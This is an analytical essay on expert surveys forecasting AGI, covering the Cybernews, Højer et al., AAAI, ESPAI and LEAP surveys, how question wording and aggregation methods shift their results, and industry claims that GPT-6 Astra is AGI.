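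A definition's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. AI Impacts has used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016, which makes its surveys easier to compare than most. But "every task" in that definition now includes supervising teams of AI agents, a job few of the 2016 respondents could have had in mind.

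## Asking whether today's systems already count as AGI

From 1 to 9 October 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would arrive, and some of them answered that it already had. They took the survey online, and all of them had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, preprints included. Playtech gives the percentages, which fit whole numbers of people:

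| When AGI arrives | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 |
| Any other answer | 30.1% | 31 |

Cybernews's threshold was loose. Respondents had to decide how wide a "wide range" of tasks must be, and it is hard to say which tasks are new to a model whose training text covers much of the internet. This left researchers plenty of room to call Astra AGI, yet almost four in five did not.

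A few answers seem unreliable. The survey described superintelligence as far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields, and 5.9% of respondents, about six people, said it already exists. It is unclear which system they had in mind. They may have been thinking of unreleased models, or they may have answered in a hurry. Only 23 people are in the top row of the table, so a few hasty answers could noticeably change the headline figure.

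### Expecting AGI soon, but only after a breakthrough

Cybernews also asked what it would take to reach AGI. A majority of respondents (52.4%, or 54 people) said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough.

Many respondents must have combined the first of these answers with an early date:

- AGI exists or will within five years: 23 + 25 + 20 = 68 people
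- Smallest possible overlap with the 54 who want a breakthrough: 68 + 54 − 103 = 19 people

If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people (18% of the sample) think both that AGI is here or at most five years away and that it requires a breakthrough. The true number could be as high as 54. If nobody who thinks AGI already exists also thinks it needs a breakthrough, those 19 all come from the 45 people who expect AGI within five years, and make up at least 42% of them.

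This combination is consistent if they expect the breakthrough soon. Someone who sees a 13% chance of it each year should give it an even chance within five years, because the chance of five years without it is 0.87⁵, or about 0.5. They may also expect AI to help find it. In the same survey, 26.2% said that AI can already improve itself with little human involvement, and 21.4% expected this within two years. More respondents believed in self-improving AI than in AGI, so at least four think that AI can already improve itself but is not yet AGI. The top step of the 2022 scale combined the two, on the assumption that they would arrive together.

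Researchers may also interpret "breakthrough" differently. One might count OpenAI's o1, which made long chains of reasoning central to language models in 2024, as a fundamental breakthrough, while another would call it an improvement to an existing method. If advances of that size count, the next one could come soon.

Other answers fit together less well. If AGI exists, the methods that produced it were enough. But 23 people said that AGI exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough, so at least three gave the first answer without the second. They may have taken "current methods" to exclude whatever companies use in secret. A table of each person's answers to both questions would show how many such cases there were, and a follow-up question about when the breakthrough will come would explain most of the rest.

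Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share of respondents who think a breakthrough is needed rises to 69.6% for superintelligence. It concludes that, for most respondents, current progress would not be enough to reach either AGI or superintelligence. Two thirds of respondents say AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so the conclusion is fair as a statement about methods but could easily be misread as saying that most of them think AGI is far away.

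### Are language models intelligent?

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether they agreed that "current LLM-based systems are intelligent", with four possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete responses through social media and mailing lists in fields including language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy. About 71% disagreed, and about 60% disagreed when asked about future systems "based on a similar technology".

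Respondents had to use their own idea of intelligence, but Højer and colleagues also asked them what it consisted of. Of ten criteria, the most popular were generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%), with little difference between fields or career stages. For each of these three, between 54% and 59% of respondents thought current systems lacked it. Respondents therefore disagreed more about whether language models have intelligence than about what it is.

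Senior researchers were the most sceptical, with about 77% disagreeing that the systems were intelligent, whereas 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed that they were. The 16.2% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call language models intelligent. Working towards that goal may make people see more progress, but people who already see progress may also be more likely to adopt the goal, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. About 73% of those who named "AI" as their main research area did not think the systems were intelligent, so AI researchers were not simply praising their own field.

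These answers don't show how close language models were to AGI. More respondents called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent, though nobody thinks ants are close to AGI. Conversely, 23% included having a body among their criteria, and someone who requires a body would not call any office program intelligent, however capable it was. Several respondents objected to the yes-or-no format and wrote that intelligence is a matter of degree. Højer and colleagues had considered a scale but chose the simpler format, partly because different kinds of minds may not fit on a single scale.

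### A question about a method

The most widely quoted result from 2025 is about whether current methods can lead to AGI, not where AI stands today. It comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which accompanied a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. About two thirds of the respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder. When asked about the prospects of reaching AGI by "scaling up current approaches", 76% called success "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

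Suppose one expert thinks AI has come 90% of the way to AGI but needs a new kind of memory for the rest. Another thinks it has come 30% of the way and that more computing power will be enough to cover the rest. The first would answer "unlikely" and the second "likely", although the first places AI much higher on the scale. The answers also don't show when experts expect AGI, since a new method could arrive next year or never.

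Press reports blurred the distinction in different ways. Fortune (2025) kept the phrase "scaling up current approaches". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed it to scaling up large language models, as did a photo caption on an AFP news agency story by Barfield. The Decoder's headline left out scaling and reported that most researchers doubted language models could achieve AGI. IBM's *Beyond big models* gave the finding as "deep learning alone isn't enough".

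These are four different claims. "Current approaches" covers more than language models. A researcher who expects language models to reach AGI with better training, but not with more computing power alone, would agree with the survey's statement but not with The Decoder's headline. IBM's version is broader because it rules out even neural networks that nobody has designed yet. Calling a method a "dead end" is a different claim again, since a method that cannot produce AGI alone might still be one component of it.

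Even if Astra is AGI, the 76% were not necessarily wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science in 2025 that the gains from scaling had been incremental and expensive since GPT-4. Models have become far more capable since then, but scale is only part of the reason. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and was the company's first model whose training other models helped supervise in a significant way. Supporters and sceptics of scaling can therefore disagree about whether the chips or the new method explain Astra's abilities.

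Tech Brew (2025) reported in April on another survey of researchers, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. One person can hold both this view and the one in the AAAI result, though they seem opposed, because research includes the search for new methods and "inevitably" sets no deadline.

### "AGI has arrived"

Company leaders have been much more willing than most researchers to say that AGI is here, though their claims have varied from month to month. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. In April, Greg Brockman said he was still "70-80% there". At the launch of Astra on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified.

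Brockman made a more careful claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold." He was predicting other people's judgments, so a survey can test the claim. If "most people" means researchers and the threshold is the one Cybernews used, Astra had not crossed it by early October, when 22.3% of respondents said that AGI existed. But Brockman's forecast also covered the next model, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the survey had closed.

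The AGI Society found no definition in his statement, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test the machine could pass or fail. Brockman's own claim would have been easier to assess if he had tied it to such a test.

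On 6 September, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, without Brockman's reservations. It was his second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026). The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, his working definition then was an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. A program could meet that definition with one lucky product, which has little to do with how many kinds of task it can perform.

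Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra, and his post mentioned 400,000 more to come. The Next Web rightly adds that this does not make him wrong. But his word should count for little without reasons, and he offered none that a sceptic could check. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI.

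### The arguments behind the verdicts

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that there were "no evidence and no definitions" behind the post. Forrester, which had accepted Astra as AGI, accuses Marcus of changing standards himself. He had helped develop the AGI score but judged Astra by his ten tasks from a bet. Forrester considers several of these tasks closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The accusation has some merit, since winning the bet and getting a 100% AGI score would require quite different machines. But Marcus had no AGI score for Astra to cite when he replied, unless someone had calculated one in the few days since its launch.

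In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI is here confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. The three consider that flexibility the historical core of the idea of AGI. They also argue that language models approximate statistical patterns, which is not the same as general intelligence.

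The first half of this argument is easier to test than the second. Results on Epoch AI's work tasks support the first half, because models with very high benchmark scores still fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff. But gaming cannot explain every result, since a model that solves an open problem in mathematics could not have seen the answer beforehand. Such a proof is evidence of capability in one field but, like AlphaGo's victories, is little evidence of generality.

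The claim about statistical approximation matters only if AGI depends on how a system works inside, and most survey definitions cover only what a system can do. Under LEAP's definition, a system that met the threshold in every desk occupation would count as AGI even if it only approximated patterns. The reply that such a system could never meet the threshold is a prediction that performance on real work will eventually test. Anyone who would still not call the system AGI after it met the threshold is using a different definition.

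In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig took the opposite view, that AGI had already arrived. The best argument for it is that a language model's mistakes show that it does many things badly, not that it is narrow. Anyone who accepts this should also accept that AGI arrived well before Astra and was less momentous than the word suggests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reply that being able to attempt a task is not the same as mastering it. Much of the dispute is about how well a system must perform a task before the task counts towards its generality. Morris and colleagues tried to make that choice explicit with their levels.

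### Why the surveys do not form a trend

It is tempting to line up these results by date and look for a change of mind:

| Survey | Date | Responses | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 | Whether current language models are intelligent | 29% agree |
| AAAI | Published by March 2025 | 475 | Whether scaling current approaches will yield AGI | 76% say unlikely |
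| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | When AGI will arrive | 22.3% say it exists |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | What reaching AGI requires | 52.4% say a breakthrough |

Comparing the first row with the third, or the second with the fourth, doesn't show how researchers' opinions changed, because the questions differ. The first comparison would suggest that researchers became less impressed with AI, from 29% to 22.3%. The second would suggest that they became more optimistic, because the share of sceptics falls from 76% to 52.4%. In a hypothetical case, 30 of every 100 researchers in early 2025 think language models are intelligent and 10 think they are AGI, and by late 2026 the numbers have risen to 50 and 22. Both beliefs have become much more common, but comparing the first survey's 30 with the second survey's 22 would show a decline.

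The questions about methods are more alike, but Cybernews offered an intermediate answer, that current methods might be enough. A respondent who would have told the AAAI that success was "unlikely" could choose it without having changed their mind. By October 2026, "current" methods also included everything companies had invented since the AAAI survey.

Differences between samples could produce a false trend even if the surveys used identical wording. Based on figures from Højer and colleagues, about 30% of a sample with four senior researchers for every student would call language models intelligent, compared with about 40% of a sample with equal numbers of each.

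Leaving an item unticked in a list of what current AI systems lack is not the same as saying that they have it, but such answers are easily misread that way. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 47% did not tick embodiment, even though ChatGPT has no body. The same problem affects their comparison with a 2022 survey, in which researchers in language processing split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the new survey, at most 36% ticked "understanding" as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign of change.

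The comparison between current and future systems in that survey is sounder, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Fewer disagreed about future systems than about current ones, and the share who strongly disagreed was 16%, down from 31%. However, Højer and colleagues warn that some respondents may have been reluctant to commit themselves about the future.

To measure a trend, someone would have to ask similar groups of researchers the same question year after year. Højer and colleagues have published their questionnaire, so anyone could repeat it. But if the question is only about "current systems", a rise in agreement could mean either that AI has improved or that researchers are applying the label more loosely. Organisers could tell these apart by also asking about one fixed system every time, such as the original GPT-4. Since that system does not change, if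 more researchers called it AGI in 2028 than in 2026, their standards would have changed.

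## How the wording of a question moves the answer

Survey organisers can measure how much wording matters by writing two versions of a question and randomly assigning each respondent one of them. Comparing surveys that differ in both their questions and their respondents cannot isolate the effect of wording. Large random groups should have similar views on average, so a big difference between their answers has to come from the questions. If both versions ask about the same event, the difference is a framing effect. AI Impacts has run such experiments since the first round of ESPAI in 2016, and some of the effects are larger than the changes in opinion from one round to the next.

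### Tasks and occupations

One group of respondents answers a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group answers a question about the full automation of labour, which comes when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both groups are told to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues report that 1,714 people answered the first question in 2023 and 774 answered the second.

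An occupation is made up of tasks. A nurse takes blood, updates records and decides which patient to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, so they can do the nurse's job. The same holds for every other job, which means that HLMI implies full automation. Full automation could even come first, if some tasks belong to no occupation. Its date should therefore be the same as the date for HLMI or earlier, but in every round respondents put it decades later:

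| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years | Wait for full automation ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The dates for 2024 come from the news site Portfolio.hu's summary of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026, but the researchers gave the 2042 date in December 2024, long before they could try GPT-6 Astra.

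The gap has shrunk since 2022, but this does not necessarily mean that researchers have become more consistent. They now expect both events sooner, and a shorter wait leaves less room for a gap. In relative terms, the two groups moved further apart between 2016 and 2024, as the expected wait for full automation rose from 2.7 times to about four times the expected wait for HLMI.

Whether forecasts move earlier or later over time can depend on the wording of the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. A journalist who saw only the answers about full automation would have reported growing doubt about AI, even though the HLMI date had hardly changed.

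The two questions went to different people, so these results do not show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. Some might have changed an answer if they had seen both. AI Impacts could find out by asking a third group both questions and counting how many still put full automation later.

Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation as evidence of framing effects, but they misquote the survey's definition of HLMI, giving Müller and Bostrom's wording instead. Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, a long gap would be unremarkable, since machines could match typical workers in most professions long before they beat everyone in all of them. The gap is puzzling only because the survey's actual definition of HLMI is at least as demanding as full automation.

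### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI also varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the year in which each will apply, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half see three future years and give a probability for each, which is the fixed-years framing. In the 2022 round, those years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, according to AI Impacts, and 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for full automation, according to the questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022). Each person gets the same framing throughout the survey.

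In 2023, respondents who were asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50% gave answers that put it 17 years away, in 2040. Respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave answers that imply a 50% chance after 34 years, in 2057. This second wording, called the fixed-years framing, also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

This 17-year effect is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. If AI Impacts had used only fixed years in one round and only fixed probabilities in the next, it could have found a large change even if the researchers had not changed their minds. Because it used both framings each time and gave them equal weight, the 13-year shift is much more credible. Grace and colleagues add that even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022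 figure of 37 years.

The reason the framings produce different answers is less clear. Asking for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving implies that such a year exists, which may encourage respondents to think of HLMI as a matter of time. Asking for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years may instead lead a cautious person to enter three low numbers. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate.

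The form of the answer cannot explain the gap between HLMI and full automation, since AI Impacts used both framings for both questions.

### From three answers to one date

The dates in the table come from curves that AI Impacts makes by combining all respondents' answers, not from the median answers. In 2016, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, by 2056, while the table has 2061.

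It first fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. Here, this is a curve that starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control its shape and how far it stretches into the future. It then averages the heights of the curves at each year. The group's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In this example, three invented respondents give answers that fit the simplest gamma curve. On that curve, the chance within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the number of years to a 50% chance.

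| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 55 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 20 | 66 | 85% |
| Ben | 6 | 40 | 133 | 61% |
| Carla | 152 | 1,000 | 3,322 | 4% |

The average of the last column is 50%, so the group's combined date is 55 years away. The median of the three 50% answers is 40 years, and their mean is 353 years. Carla's scepticism makes the combined date later than the median, but it has a limited effect. If she had said 10,000 years instead of 1,000, the combined date would have moved from 55 to 58 years away, and the mean would have risen to 3,353 years.

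The choice of summary also matters in the real data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median date for a 50% chance was therefore 2116, compared with 2136 on the combined curve. The combined curve for 2023 also happens to reach 50% in 2116, so comparing it with the 2016 median would suggest that nothing had changed, even though the date on the combined curve had moved from 2136 to 2116.

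The difference is larger for a 10% chance. The median answer in 2016 was 2066, but the combined curve reached 10% before 2037. A minority can cause this by raising the early part of the curve. If one respondent in five gives full automation a 50% chance by a certain year and the other four rule it out, the average is 10%.

The curves are also used to estimate answers that respondents never gave. Suppose someone puts the chance of full automation at 3% within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 15% within 50. The simplest gamma curve fits these answers well and reaches 50% after about 210 years. A straight line fits them perfectly and reaches 50% after 167. The difference of more than 40 years comes entirely from the type of curve. This matters much more for full automation than for HLMI, because the combined date for full automation in 2023 was 93 years away, while the latest year on the form was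 only 50 years away.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined these choices in a reanalysis of the survey. One alternative is to take the median of the curves instead of the mean. Another is to pool the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, on the view that they concern the same event. In 2023, a pooled curve would have reached 50% between 2047 and 2116, depending on how much weight each question got.

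The survey's best-known date is the answer for HLMI alone, which is earlier than the answer for full automation even though the two questions are arguably the same. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported 2059 for HLMI and admitted that the figure was "biasedly" leaving out full automation, which had produced much later estimates in 2016. Later changes to the code and the data cleaning turned 2059 into the 2060 in the table.

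### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions, and the survey contains some evidence about most of them. Portfolio.hu reports that the cause was still unclear in the latest round.

Only respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those asked about full automation could allow for a war or a collapse in research, which would make their dates later, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two questions. The combined HLMI curve of 2023 reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be at roughly 30% in 2037, when the curve for full automation is at only 10%. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have to put the chance of something derailing science by 2037 at about two-thirds,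 which few of them can have believed.

A more promising explanation is the sequence of questions before the one on full automation. Respondents first predict when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Next, they name an existing occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and say when that will happen. They then give a date for all occupations, which can hardly be earlier than the date they just gave for one difficult job. The HLMI group does not have to think of a difficult task first.

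Other answers in the survey suggest that the HLMI group overlooked the hardest tasks, even though the question covered "every task". Some respondents gave dates for specific tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of 27 years for that task, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Respondents thus expected machines to do every task three years before they could do this one. That order is impossible, although three years is a small difference between such uncertain forecasts.

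The answers about full automation may therefore be more carefully considered, but they are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who has just concentrated on an obstacle may exaggerate it. For example, AI solved one of the mathematicians' problems in 2026, not in 2050. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking half of the full-automation group the final question first.

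"Task" may also suggest something short with a clear result, like a benchmark exercise, whereas "occupation" suggests a person who deals with customers, notices when something is wrong and takes the blame for mistakes. If so, respondents think a job involves more than its tasks. They could be right about jobs as people usually describe them, since a list of a nurse's duties may omit much of what a good nurse does, but HLMI covers every task, including those nobody has written down. The survey doesn't test this explanation separately, because the wording and the sequence always change together.

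Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated are evidence against this being the main cause:

| Type of occupation | Times named |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 56 |
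| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sport and media | 39 |

Surgeons and some scientists work with their hands, but the most popular category is desk jobs, and construction and repair are not among the top five. If respondents think mathematicians will be automated after plumbers, leaving out physical work should not make their forecast dates much earlier.

Some people may have read "feasible" as "adopted", despite the instruction. Someone who imagines the last hospital dismissing its last surgeon will give a later date than someone who imagines a machine that could replace one. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on what they noticed when they tested the questions. But it would explain the whole 2023 gap only if the group had allowed about seven decades for adoption on average, even though the question stresses feasibility. A follow-up question about when all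 occupations *will* be automated would show how many respondents had made this mistake, because those who had would give the same date for both questions.

Carelessness, though a simpler explanation, doesn't account for full automation coming out later in all four rounds, because careless answers would scatter in both directions. There are signs of carelessness elsewhere in the survey, however. When respondents estimated how much progress AI would have lost with half the resources, far more answered 0% or 100% than Grace and colleagues expected, and the researchers suspected that people had misunderstood the question. Carelessness could also strengthen the other causes, since a person who spends ten seconds on "every task" is more likely to answer from a first impression than one who stops to list some tasks.

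The sequence of questions and the picture of a whole job fit this evidence best. Disruption and adoption probably add some years but seem too weak to explain most of the gap.

### Are the dates worth anything?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, reviewed the 2023 round under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Some critics go further and argue that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. If so, the dates carry little information however carefully the organisers word the questions. The gap between the answers supports this view, because people with a settled forecast should not give a date seven decades later when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks.

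The size of the changes between rounds is another reason for doubt. From 2022 to 2023, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the forecast for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the one for full automation by 48. It is odd that opinions changed so little about particular tasks and so much about all tasks together, even though new evidence about AI could reasonably affect distant dates more than near ones. Perhaps respondents based their answers to the broad questions on a general impression of AI, which ChatGPT's success had changed.

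AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey keeps all its wordings because the answers are sensitive to them, and that its reports highlight this sensitivity. It accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable and says readers should treat them as rough estimates. Its main defence is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones.

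The *FAQ* also notes that wording does not always matter this much. After Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its question about human extinction, AI Impacts could point to three versions of that question, each given to a different random group. The median answer to each was either 5% or 10%. The *FAQ* treats these results as similar, though they differ by a factor of two, as 17 and 34 years do. Whether a factor of two counts as agreement depends on how the reader will use the number.

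The same is true of the dates. Suppose a government in 2023 wanted to begin preparing if machines had at least a 10% chance of outperforming all workers within 15 years. The combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, so the government should have begun under either wording. A pension fund that needed the year of a 50% chance would have had to choose between 2047 and 2116, with no basis in the survey for choosing. The critics' conclusion is right for the fund but too strong for the government, although the 10% dates are early partly because a minority can influence an average.

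Some evidence supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. But forecasters who underestimate progress over 18 months can still overestimate it over 20 years, especially if the last few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest. ESPAI's question about how far each field has come provides weaker support. The 2023 answers implied a median wait of 19 years if progress continued at a constant speed, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation.

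The criticism weakens comparisons over time less than it weakens any single date. Both dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and again in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that the 2022 to 2023 shifts were both statistically significant among respondents who had named years. Because the wording stayed the same, any bias it causes should have affected each round similarly, unless respondents had begun to read the questions differently.

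### What this means for placement questions

ESPAI's experiments with HLMI, full automation and the two framings all concern future dates, so they do not show how much wording would change a judgement about where AI stands today. The effect might be smaller, because a placement has to stay on the scale, while a date can be pushed back by centuries, and because respondents can try today's systems for themselves. Even with such access, estimates of the share of human tasks that AI could already do ranged from 0% to 100% in the 2018 survey of AI conference participants.

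The 2022 survey with the four-step scale cannot fill this gap. Several versions of its questionnaire circulated, but nobody assigned them to respondents at random. If readers of one forum had mostly used the Google form and readers of another the SurveyMonkey form, a difference between their ratings could have come from the forms or from differences between the two groups of readers.

To test the effect of wording, organisers need two wordings that should lead to the same placement. "Tasks" and "occupations" do not meet this requirement. Suppose every office job consists of ten tasks, and AI can do nine in each. AI can do 90% of the tasks but cannot take over a single job, so placements of 90% and 0% would both be correct. The two words are equivalent only at the top of the scale, where AI can do everything.

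A better pair of questions would ask one random group what percentage of the tasks on a list AI can do as well as a typical office worker, and another what percentage it cannot. The two averages should add up to 100%. If they were 70% and 45%, the second group would in effect have placed AI at 55%, 15 points lower than the first group placed the same systems.

The organisers could test the order of questions in the same experiment. Half of each group would first name a task that AI still does badly, much as ESPAI's respondents name a job that will be hard to automate, and then place AI on the scale. If they placed AI lower than the other half did, a survey that opened with questions about AI's failures would make AI look further from AGI than one that went straight to the scale.

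## Scenario choices and panel votes in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts about overall AI progress are hard to score. Anyone can look up a benchmark result, but in 2030 people may still disagree about how far AI has come. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks respondents to forecast what panelists will say at a later date, and scores the forecasts against the panelists' answers.

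*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of a survey that began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

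### Three worlds for the end of 2030

One question in the first wave describes three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predict what percentage of LEAP panelists will then choose each one as the best match. The descriptions run to about two pages. These are some of their main points:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast improvements to existing technologies, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
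| Freelance programming | About half of all eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere | Cars go wherever a human driver can | Cars are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

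The question is about what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts if AI is typically at least as reliable as a suitable professional of 2025 and costs no more than that professional would earn in the same time.

The average expert predicted that 28% of panelists would choose slow progress and 23% rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute will ask the panel to choose in December 2030. If the panel no longer exists or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit another with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

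AI can advance unevenly from one column to the next. By late 2026 it had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which does not fit well with a world where AI rarely solves hard problems. But in the humanoid robot test of November 2026, language models could barely load a dishwasher, which falls short of even the slow world. The instructions tell respondents to choose the scenario that fits best "in sum", so each panelist has to weigh the proof against the robot test result, just as experts weigh different abilities when they place AI on a single scale.

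### The dispute over the slow world

In November 2025, within days of the paper's release, Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the slow world was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and objected that respondents had no lower option. Someone who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level had to give the same answer as someone who expected every ability in the first column. Bouchard also feared that anchoring would lead respondents to treat the lowest option as the least that could happen.

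Murphy replied in the comments that "best matching" covers any world slower than the slow scenario. He added that some people had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. In a comment on another critical post, titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), Bouchard put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

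The slow world is not AGI by LEAP's own definition, which requires AI to outperform top professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job. AI in the slow world can handle only half of eight-hour programming jobs, which is enough to fail that definition. Bouchard argued that the slow world was still too advanced to be the lowest option. The best evidence for this was that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. But the slow world requires less than that, because its robots work only in some homes and need occasional help.

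The complaint about the missing option is harder to answer. Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels", which fits the option Bouchard wanted but not the one respondents read. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, agreed that a fourth option for progress slower than in all three scenarios might have helped. But he doubted that the wording had much effect, because respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%. He reasoned that if they had considered it very advanced, they would have expected more panelists to choose it.

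Bouchard answered that people could explain away any result like this. If 95% had gone to the slow world, defenders could have said that respondents had seen through the wording. Only an experiment can settle this. The institute could offer a random half of the panel the fourth option and see whether the two lowest options together got much more than 28%. Murphy wrote that LEAP already includes tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

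The institute has found large effects of this kind before. In a 2023 survey, its median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, with examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, it was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Murphy considers this a problem with measuring very small probabilities, which would not affect an answer like 28%. But if a respondent agreed with Bouchard that the slow world had a one-in-a-thousand chance, they could not report that belief on a form with no option that low.

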